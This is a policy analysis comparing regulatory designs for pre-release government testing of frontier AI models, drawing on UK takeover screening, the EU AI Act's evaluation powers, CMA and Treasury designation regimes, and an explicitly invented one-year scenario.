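Parliament could combine a lighter standing duty with discretion for the regulator. Every developer in a defined class would only have to notify the regulator of its models, and the regulator would decide which ones to call in for full examination. The regulator would know which models existed without having to test them all.

Britain already screens company takeovers this way. The EU's rules for the most capable AI models also make notification compulsory and examination discretionary, but they don't require developers to wait for clearance.

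### How Britain screens takeovers

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, in force since January 2022, lets ministers restrict or block deals that could threaten national security. It applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

Some buyers must notify the government and get its approval before they complete a deal. This duty applies when a buyer gains control of a company that carries out certain activities in the UK, usually by raising its shareholding or voting rights above 25%, above 50% or to at least 75%. Ministers list these activities in regulations, which cover 17 sectors, including defence, energy and AI.

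The secretary of state can also call in deals that nobody has to notify. These include acquisitions of companies in unlisted sectors, smaller stakes that still give the buyer influence over a company's policy, and purchases of assets such as land, source code or algorithms. The secretary of state must reasonably suspect that a deal has happened or is planned, and that it may create a risk to national security. For a completed deal, the call-in must come within six months of the government learning about it and normally within five years of the deal itself. The secretary of state can call in each deal only once. A buyer can notify voluntarily to find out sooner whether its deal will be called in.

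Once officials accept a notification, the secretary of state has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. Part 2 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* then allows another 30 working days for the full assessment, which the secretary of state can extend by 45. Any further extension needs the buyer's agreement. The clock stops while officials wait for an answer to a formal demand for information.

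The legal test gets stricter as the review goes on. The secretary of state can call in a deal on reasonable suspicion, but to extend the review by 45 days must reasonably believe that the deal has created or would create a risk. To block the deal or impose conditions, the secretary of state must be satisfied of that risk on the balance of probabilities. An AI law could copy this sequence, which the Clement-Jones clause lacks.

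Under section 13 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a deal that needed approval but went ahead without it is legally void. Completing such a deal without a reasonable excuse is also a crime. The law firm Ashurst puts the maximum penalties at five years in prison and a fine of 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is greater. A buyer that failed to notify can ask the government to validate the deal afterwards.

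The government has been lenient with these buyers. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, it identified 42 possible offences in the year to March 2026 and penalised nobody, accepting the companies' assurances that they had taken steps to prevent a repeat. White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) adds that no one has paid a penalty for failing to notify since the regime began. Voiding is probably the main incentive to come forward, because a buyer without legal title will struggle to resell the company or borrow against it.

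The Cabinet Office ran the regime until this summer, when the government announced that the regime would move to Jonathan Reynolds's business department. Reynolds, who rejected a testing mandate in December, was due to take over a system of compulsory notification and call-in.

### What the government examined in a year

The government received 1,324 notifications between April 2025 and March 2026, up from 1,143 the year before, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It finished its initial review of 1,220 and called in 54 of them:

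share examined in full = 54 ÷ 1,220 ≈ 4.4%

It also called in six deals that nobody had notified, which officials found by monitoring the market, according to Bristows. In the same year as the 60 call-ins, it issued nine final orders, one blocking a deal and eight attaching conditions.

The government decided whether to clear or call in each notified deal within 30 working days. But the 30 days start only when officials accept the notification, and acceptance has been taking longer. The average for a mandatory notification rose from seven working days to 11, which Norton Rose Fulbright says the government attributes to the larger number of notifications. Decisions to call in these deals took another 29 working days on average. The parties had therefore waited about eight weeks before the full assessment began, and the assessment could take up to 75 more working days without their agreement.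 The total could reach 115 working days, or 23 weeks, plus any days when the clock stopped.

The deals that ended in final orders reached the government by several routes. The table combines the notification figures in Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) with Norton Rose Fulbright's breakdown of the orders.

| How the deal reached the government | Number | Final orders | Orders as a share |
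|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory notification | 1,135 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Voluntary notification | 147 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Late application to validate a void deal | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| Called in without any notification | 6 | 3 | 50% |

Mandatory notifications made up 86% of the total but led to only a third of the final orders. The only deal the government blocked was a Chinese-backed purchase of assets from Versarien, a British materials company. Buyers do not have to notify the government of asset purchases, so ministers could not have stopped this one if they had been able to examine only deals that required notification.

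These figures don't show that the mandatory duty is useless. Officials call in an unnotified deal only when they already suspect something, so a high share of orders is expected. The duty may also deter some risky buyers from attempting a deal they would have to notify. The numbers are small, and an order may concern a deal that reached the government in the previous year.

The share of notified deals called in has hardly changed. RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* puts it at 4.4% of 847 reviewed notifications in 2023–24 and 4.5% the year after. If the extra notifications since then had all been harmless, the share should have fallen. They may have been about as risky as the earlier ones, or officials may call in more deals when they receive more notifications.

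### An ageing list and cautious lawyers

Ministers can change the list of sensitive activities by regulations, but they had not done so by March 2026, more than four years after the regime began. As a result, the list's definition of AI could still cover a company that only used off-the-shelf AI as an internal tool, and a buyer might need national security clearance to acquire it.

The government consulted on a new list between July and October 2025. In its response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), it promised to limit the AI category mostly to companies that create or modify AI systems, and to exclude those that use AI systems for routine business or under licence. Some respondents wanted a threshold based on computing power, but the announced changes do not include one.

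Large water companies will join the list, and semiconductors and critical minerals will get their own categories. The number of sectors will rise from 17 to 19, according to KPMG (2026). In late September, the regulations needed to bring the new list into force were still pending.

If the scope of an access duty took more than four years to update, it would be badly out of date, because the compute needed for a given capability falls so quickly. Slow updates are less serious for takeovers because ministers can call in deals that the list has missed, although they have to find them first.

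Lawyers who advise on deals complain mostly about the breadth of the duty. Ashurst points out that the regime has few or no minimum thresholds, so it catches companies that do very little in a sensitive sector. Reed Smith (2026) told the government that the rules are so technical that most businesses will still need professional advice to apply them. Norton Rose Fulbright suggests that a 95.6% clearance rate may mean the government is reviewing too many harmless deals, including entirely British ones.

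The Cabinet Office cites the same clearance rate as evidence that the burden is low. The rate can't settle the matter, because it doesn't measure the burden of going through a review. Norton Rose Fulbright itself says that a national security review is generally much less onerous than a competition review of a merger. Companies also seem to understand the regime better now. In the consultation, 78% of respondents said they knew what made a call-in more likely, up from 63% in 2023, though only 36 people answered online and many of them were lawyers.

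Buyers have good reason to notify when in doubt. Suppose notifying costs £50,000 in fees and delay, and a buyer's lawyers see a 1% chance that the rules cover its £20 million deal. Not notifying puts the whole purchase at risk, an expected loss of up to £200,000 (1% × £20 million). The buyer therefore notifies, even though the rules almost certainly don't cover the deal. Harsher penalties for not notifying will bring the government more unnecessary notifications.

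### The EU's rules for AI models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. As adopted in 2024, Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of a model meeting the legal test or of learning that it will. The test is based mainly on training compute, so the Commission may hear about a model before its developer finishes training it.

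The developer can argue that its model meets the test but exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also classify a model that nobody has told it about.

Notification comes with duties that last as long as the model is on the market. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date, including how they trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and give information to companies that build on the model.

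Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. Every covered model therefore gets some testing, but from its own developer.

The European Commission has two separate powers to check this work. Article 91 lets it demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, using its own staff or independent experts the Commission appoints.

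Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it must have one of two grounds. It can evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Or it can investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This second ground doesn't require a prior demand for information, and the words "in particular" suggest that it doesn't require an alert either. The Commission could thus evaluate a model without first showing that it was dangerous, which AISI could not do under the Clement-Jones clause.

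The AI Office may talk to the developer about the developer's own tests and safeguards before asking for access, but it doesn't have to. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusal.

Article 92 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. AI Tech Connect explains that developers' main duties had already applied for a year, but the Commission could not enforce them until August. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change Article 92's wording.

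More detailed rules followed within days. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It requires each access decision to specify the technical means, the parts of the model and the conditions of access. Depending on the evaluation's purpose, the Commission can ask for source code, weights, the computers that host the model or everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also set a minimum connection speed and make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't watch the tests.

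The regulation also requires the Commission, when it appoints an outside expert, to consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that the expert is not independent. Neither British draft clause is nearly this detailed. AISI's trouble with short testing windows and final configurations suggests that a British law would need that detail.

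By early December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how well they work.

### Waiting for clearance

The most important difference between the two regimes is what happens after a company notifies.

| | UK takeovers | EU models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| When the company must notify | Before it completes the deal | Within two weeks of meeting the test, or of knowing that it will |
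| While officials decide whether to examine | The deal has to wait | The developer can release the model |
| Officials' deadline for that decision | 30 working days | None |
| Ground for a full examination | Reasonable suspicion of a possible risk | Insufficient information on compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| If the company doesn't notify | The deal is void, and the buyer may face prosecution | The developer may face a fine |

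A notifiable deal cannot proceed until a British minister acts, so the companies suffer if officials are slow. A model can be released unless the Commission acts to stop it, so if its officials are slow, the public may be using a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

The Commission's new rules allow it to order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. Refusing access could itself be a breach, but the Commission would still need evidence of the urgent risk, which is hard to get for a model it has not been able to test.

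Early notification partly makes up for this. If a developer notifies the Commission in January that a model will cross the threshold and releases it in June, the AI Office has five months to consult the Board and arrange access. The model won't be finished for most of that time, but the Office can be ready to test it when it is.

The British approach makes nearly everyone wait so that the government can examine a few deals. Last year the government cleared about 22 notified deals for every one it called in, and most of the cleared deals had to wait too. A six-week wait may not matter much in a takeover that has taken months to negotiate, but it could mean that an AI developer launches after a competitor instead of before it.

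A British AI law could copy the deadline but remove most of the wait. Developers might have to notify the regulator 60 days before release, and the regulator might have ten working days to call a model in. Only developers whose models were called in would have to provide access, and the others could continue as planned. The law could require a longer wait only for open weights, which developers cannot recall after release.

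### What call-in would fix in a testing law

The main advantage over a notice power alone is that the regulator gets a list of models. It could rank them by risk or draw some at random, and outsiders could compare the models it examined with those it left alone. Takeover notifications already allow this kind of comparison. White & Case reports that buyers with links to China accounted for 2% of notifications but 30% of call-ins, while British buyers accounted for 72% of notifications and 52% of call-ins. (A deal can have buyers from several countries.) These gaps may well reflect real differences in risk, but critics can ask what explains them. Without a duty to notify, critics would know only about the call-ins.

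The developer also gains some certainty. It knows it has to notify, and if the deadline passes without a call-in, it can release its model without worrying about a late demand for access. A small company unsure whether the law covered it could notify voluntarily and get an answer before launch.

Notifying the regulator of every model takes much less work than submitting every model for testing, because a developer can describe a model in a few documents without preparing a version for outsiders to test. The regulator is also less likely to build up a backlog of untested models, though notifications can still wait to be read, as the longer acceptance times for takeover notifications show.

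Over-notification would probably be a smaller problem for AI than it is for takeovers. The investment unit receives about 25 notifications a week. The four companies in GovAI's study together released about 47 models a year, so even if cautious lawyers notified three times as often as needed, the regulator would receive fewer than three notifications a week. But if the duty covered every fine-tuned model, the regulator could receive thousands a year.

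### What it would leave unsolved

Call-in depends on officials identifying the worrying cases from documents, which is harder for models than for takeovers. The risk in a takeover depends largely on who is buying and what the company makes, and both are easy to describe. In a notification about a model, the developer could report the training compute, the release date and its own test results, but it couldn't report an ability it had failed to notice.

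The regulator would therefore have to examine a much larger share of models than the 4.4% of deals that the government calls in. At 4.4%, it would test about two of 47 models a year, while AISI has been testing around 14. Parliament could improve the selection by requiring a few days of ordinary customer access with each notification, so that staff could run quick tests before deciding which models to examine. That requirement would be a small standing access duty, and it would impose some of the burdens that the design was meant to avoid.

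Officials would also still choose which models to examine, and could misuse that discretion. The takeover law requires the secretary of state to publish, and have regard to, a statement of how the government expects to use the call-in power, but the Act provides that "nothing in the statement limits the power". The current statement, from the UK Government (2024), offers as much detail as possible "given the sensitivity of national security". According to RUSI's commentary, the regime's overall figures are stable but its decisions are still hard to predict, partly because ministers have widened their idea of national security to include keeping important manufacturing in Britain. An AI regulator could widen its idea of a dangerous model in the same way.

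A call-in might also damage a developer's reputation more than a notice would. If customers knew that the regulator had looked at every model and picked only a few, they would have more reason to worry about those few.

Some developers would not notify at all. The government found 42 takeovers that had gone ahead without the required approval, and there may be others it has not found. An AI regulator would also have difficulty finding models that developers had not reported, mainly those that companies used only internally.

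The penalty that works best for takeovers is to treat the share purchase as if it had never happened, but a court can't undo the release of a model. Parliament could make a developer's contracts with British customers unenforceable if the developer had not notified the regulator, but this would punish customers who had done nothing wrong and would not affect people who had downloaded the weights for free. An AI law would have to rely on fines or a ban on sales.

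## Designating developers first, and four designs compared over one year

With notification and call-in, the regulator has to make a new decision about every model. It could instead designate developers. It would investigate a company once and give reasons for its decision, and a designated company would then have to provide access to every frontier model it planned to release. This could work well while a few companies build most of the important models, provided the regulator knows which companies they are.

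Britain already designates companies under two recent regimes, one for digital markets and one for suppliers to the financial sector.

### Strategic market status

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designate a large company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity, such as internet search. The CMA can then write rules for how the company carries out that activity.

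The activity must have a link to the UK, such as a significant number of users there. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power, which the CMA assesses by looking at least five years ahead. It must also hold a position of strategic significance, for example because many other businesses rely on it. Its group must have a turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

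The CMA must publish the notice that opens an investigation, consult the public on its proposed decision and give reasons for the final one. It has nine months to decide, which it can extend in some circumstances. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having decided not to designate. A designation lasts five years, and the CMA must start reviewing it at least nine months before it ends.

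The CMA's designation procedure would be more useful to copy than its tests, because market power is a poor guide to AI risk, but the procedure is slow. The CMA opened its first investigation, into Google's search business, on 14 January 2025 and designated the company on 10 October, three days before the deadline, according to the timetable in its *Google's general search and search advertising services*. It designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms on 22 October. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority designated Apple as having strategic market status* dates the start of the Apple case to 23 January, so the CMA seems to have used all the time allowed in that case.

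Designation alone did not change how Google had to run its search business, because the CMA still had to consult on each rule. It imposed the first on 3 June 2026, giving publishers more control over how Google uses their content in generative AI (CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). Two more followed on 17 June, with six months for Google to comply with one and three months for the other, according to SCL's *CMA announces further action on Google search services in UK*.

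More than 16 months passed between the start of the investigation and the first rule. An AI regulator that opened a case in January 2027 and worked at the same speed could not demand access until about June 2028, and the developer might have released several models by then. An AI law should therefore set out the access duty in advance, so that it applies as soon as the regulator designates a company.

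The designation should also attach to the developer rather than to one of its activities. The CMA left the Gemini AI assistant out of Google's search designation, but promised to keep this under review. A similar gap in an AI law could let a developer release a new kind of model without giving access.

The CMA also chooses whom to investigate. According to Slaughter and May's *Cloud "remains central" to CMA's approach*, many people expected it to look next at Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, as an earlier CMA inquiry had recommended. It picked Microsoft's business software instead, with a decision due in February 2027. The Act does not oblige the CMA to investigate any particular company, though it may have had good reasons for its choice. An AI regulator with the same freedom could leave a developer undesignated for years by not opening a case.

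### Critical third parties

Thousands of British financial firms depend on the same few technology suppliers. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) explains that the Treasury normally acts on a recommendation from the financial regulators and expects each case to take about six months. The supplier usually gets three months to comment, and the Treasury then takes up to three more to decide. It makes each designation through published regulations, which Parliament neither debates nor approves.

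This test is closer to what an AI law needs because it concerns the harm a company could cause rather than its market power. Under an AI version, the regulator could consider whether a developer is likely to build models capable of serious harm. It could judge this from the developer's past models and computing power, whereas Lord Clement-Jones's clause would require it to show that an unreleased model was dangerous.

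The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Treasury expects the total, now nine, to stay small. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, although the Commons Treasury Committee had recommended designating AI and cloud providers (FIN, 2026, *Government announces first critical third party designations*).

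Once the Treasury designates a supplier, a standard set of duties applies immediately. The Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook (PRA, 2024) requires the supplier to assess its own compliance within three months and then every year. Within 12 months, it must map the staff, technology and subcontractors behind its critical services and rehearse its response to a major incident with a sample of its customers. It must repeat the rehearsal at least every two years. It must also regularly test whether it could keep its critical services running through a severe but plausible disruption.

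The supplier runs these tests itself, though the regulators can demand information and investigate. The regime is therefore a good example of how to place recurring duties on a handful of companies, but not of how outsiders would test their products. A developer can release several AI models in a year, so an AI designation should require access before each release rather than on the regime's fixed timetable.

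### The developer nobody has designated

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had been monitoring banks' reliance on cloud suppliers since 2018, and in 2021 it warned that the risk could grow without more direct oversight. Parliament passed the law needed for that oversight in 2023. The rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no company until the first designations 18 months later. The importance of Amazon and Microsoft was already well known, but the regulator might have much less warning about a new AI developer.

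The EU's equivalent regime has also been slow to reach AI companies. Its financial authorities designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. Officials indicated on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers were likely to qualify in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Failures at undesignated companies can still disrupt financial services, as when outages at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, temporarily cut off access to crypto-trading venues, according to A-Team Insight.

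The regulator would have little evidence on which to designate a new developer, and might first hear of the developer when it released a model. If the developer then released another model every four months, it would release one more during a six-month designation case and two more during a nine-month one.

Parliament could let the regulator provisionally designate a company on reasonable suspicion for a few months while it investigated. Or it could let the regulator send access notices to companies it had not designated. The notice power would be quicker and would better suit a company with only one model. Either power would restore some of the discretion that designation was meant to limit, but only over companies new to the regulator.

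### A duty on everyone, with waivers

Parliament could instead require every developer above the threshold to give access and let the regulator waive the duty in suitable cases. The main practical difference from a notice power is that the developer would owe access even if the regulator did nothing, rather than only after receiving a notice. The developer would also have to come forward to ask for a waiver, so the regulator wouldn't have to discover the model first.

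One ground for a waiver would be low risk. The regulator should probably judge this from simple facts, such as whether the model is a minor update to one it has already tested. It could publish a general waiver for such updates, which would remove the need for individual requests.

The other ground would be that a trusted foreign body had already tested the model. British and EU financial regulators have taken a small step in this direction, though it is some way short of accepting each other's tests. In January 2026 they signed a memorandum on overseeing critical suppliers, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). The memorandum supports coordination and information sharing, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

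A waiver for an AI model should depend on AISI receiving the foreign tester's full results for the same version of the model, and should end if the developer changes the model substantially. American testers would be the obvious partners if AISI could rely on getting their results. The regulator should publish each waiver after the model's release, so that other developers can see which models it excused.

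### One invented year

The four main designs are easier to compare if the same models come out under each of them. Suppose there are four large developers, A, B, C and D, and one new entrant, E. Everything about the year is invented:

- A, B and C release four models each, D releases three and E releases one, making 16. All are above the scope threshold.
- Everyone obeys the law. A, B and C also tell the regulator about their models voluntarily, while D and E tell it only what the law requires.
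- A developer that owes access before release must hand over the finished model and wait 30 days. It can then release the model whatever the tests find.
- The regulator can carry out 10 full tests in the year. The releases are spread out enough that no queue forms.
- Four models are dangerous, one each from A, B, D and E. The regulator can recognise from documents which models look risky, and a full test always finds the danger.
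- E's model is the surprise. It goes on sale on 1 October, and until then nobody outside the company knows about it unless the law makes E tell the regulator.

Under the notice power, the regulator uses eight tests on models it knows about before release and saves two for any it discovers at launch. Under notification with call-in, developers notify the regulator 60 days before release. Under designation, A, B, C and D are already under the duty when the year begins, and a new designation takes six months. The regulator has no power over companies it has not designated.

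| | Standing duty | Notice power | Notification with call-in | Designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models the regulator knows of before release | 16 | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| Full tests | 10 before release | 8 before release, 2 after | 10 before release | 10 before release |
| Releases that must wait 30 days | 16 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| Dangerous models found before release | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Who can complain of unequal treatment | Developers whose models got a full test, though everyone owed access | A, B and C, because D and E never had to wait | Developers whose models the regulator called in | A, B, C and D, because E owed nothing |
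| What happens to E's model | E hands it over by 1 September | The regulator tests it while it is on sale | E notifies by 2 August, and the regulator calls it in | E owes nothing until about April, and then only for later models |

Each regulator carries out 10 tests, so the designs differ mainly in which models the regulator can choose from and how many developers have to wait.

Under the notice power, the regulator finds the fewest dangerous models before release, because it learns about D's and E's models only when the public does. The power also rewards secrecy. A, B and C were open about their plans and had eight releases delayed between them, while D said nothing and had none delayed. C might reasonably stop telling the regulator about its models the following year, and the regulator would then know of only eight models in advance.

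These complaints might fail in court, where a regulator usually needs only a rational reason for treating companies differently. Under designation, the regulator could reply that it had investigated the four large developers and had never heard of E. That would be a good legal answer, but it would leave E's dangerous model on sale.

Under the standing duty, the regulator finds all four dangerous models but also delays six releases that it never fully tests. If it waived the wait for those six as soon as it had chosen which 10 models to test fully, the numbers would be the same as under call-in.

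If the main aim is to find dangerous models before release and the second is to avoid delays, call-in ranks first, the duty second, designation third and the notice power last. A minister who cared more about avoiding delays would rank the notice power first.

### When the documents are misleading

The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that the regulator can spot risky models from documents. If A has failed to notice what its dangerous model can do, its documents will make the model look harmless. Under call-in, the regulator would then leave that model out of its 10 and find only three dangerous models before release.

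Under the standing duty, the regulator already has access to all 16 models and can run a short check on each before choosing which to test fully. Suppose the 16 checks together take as much work as one full test and show that A's model needs a closer look. The regulator can then run nine full tests, which still include all four dangerous models.

| | Dangerous models found before release | Releases that must wait 30 days |
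|---|---|---|
| Standing duty | 4 | 16 |
| Notification with call-in | 3 | 10 |
| Designation, with short checks | 3 | 15 |
| Notice power | 1 | 8 |

The standing access duty now ranks first. Under designation, testers still miss E's model, but short checks on the other 15 let them find A's. Under the notice power, they find only B's before release.

Call-in would rank first again if each notification came with a few days of ordinary customer access. The regulator could then run the same short checks, call in nine models and find all four dangerous ones, delaying only nine releases.

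The comparison also depends on the assumption that E obeys the law. A start-up abroad might not know that a British duty applied to it, or might ignore it. If E did not comply, the duty and call-in would find three dangerous models before release in the original version of the year, the same number as designation. The duty would also delay 15 releases, as designation does, so these figures would give no reason to prefer either the duty or designation.
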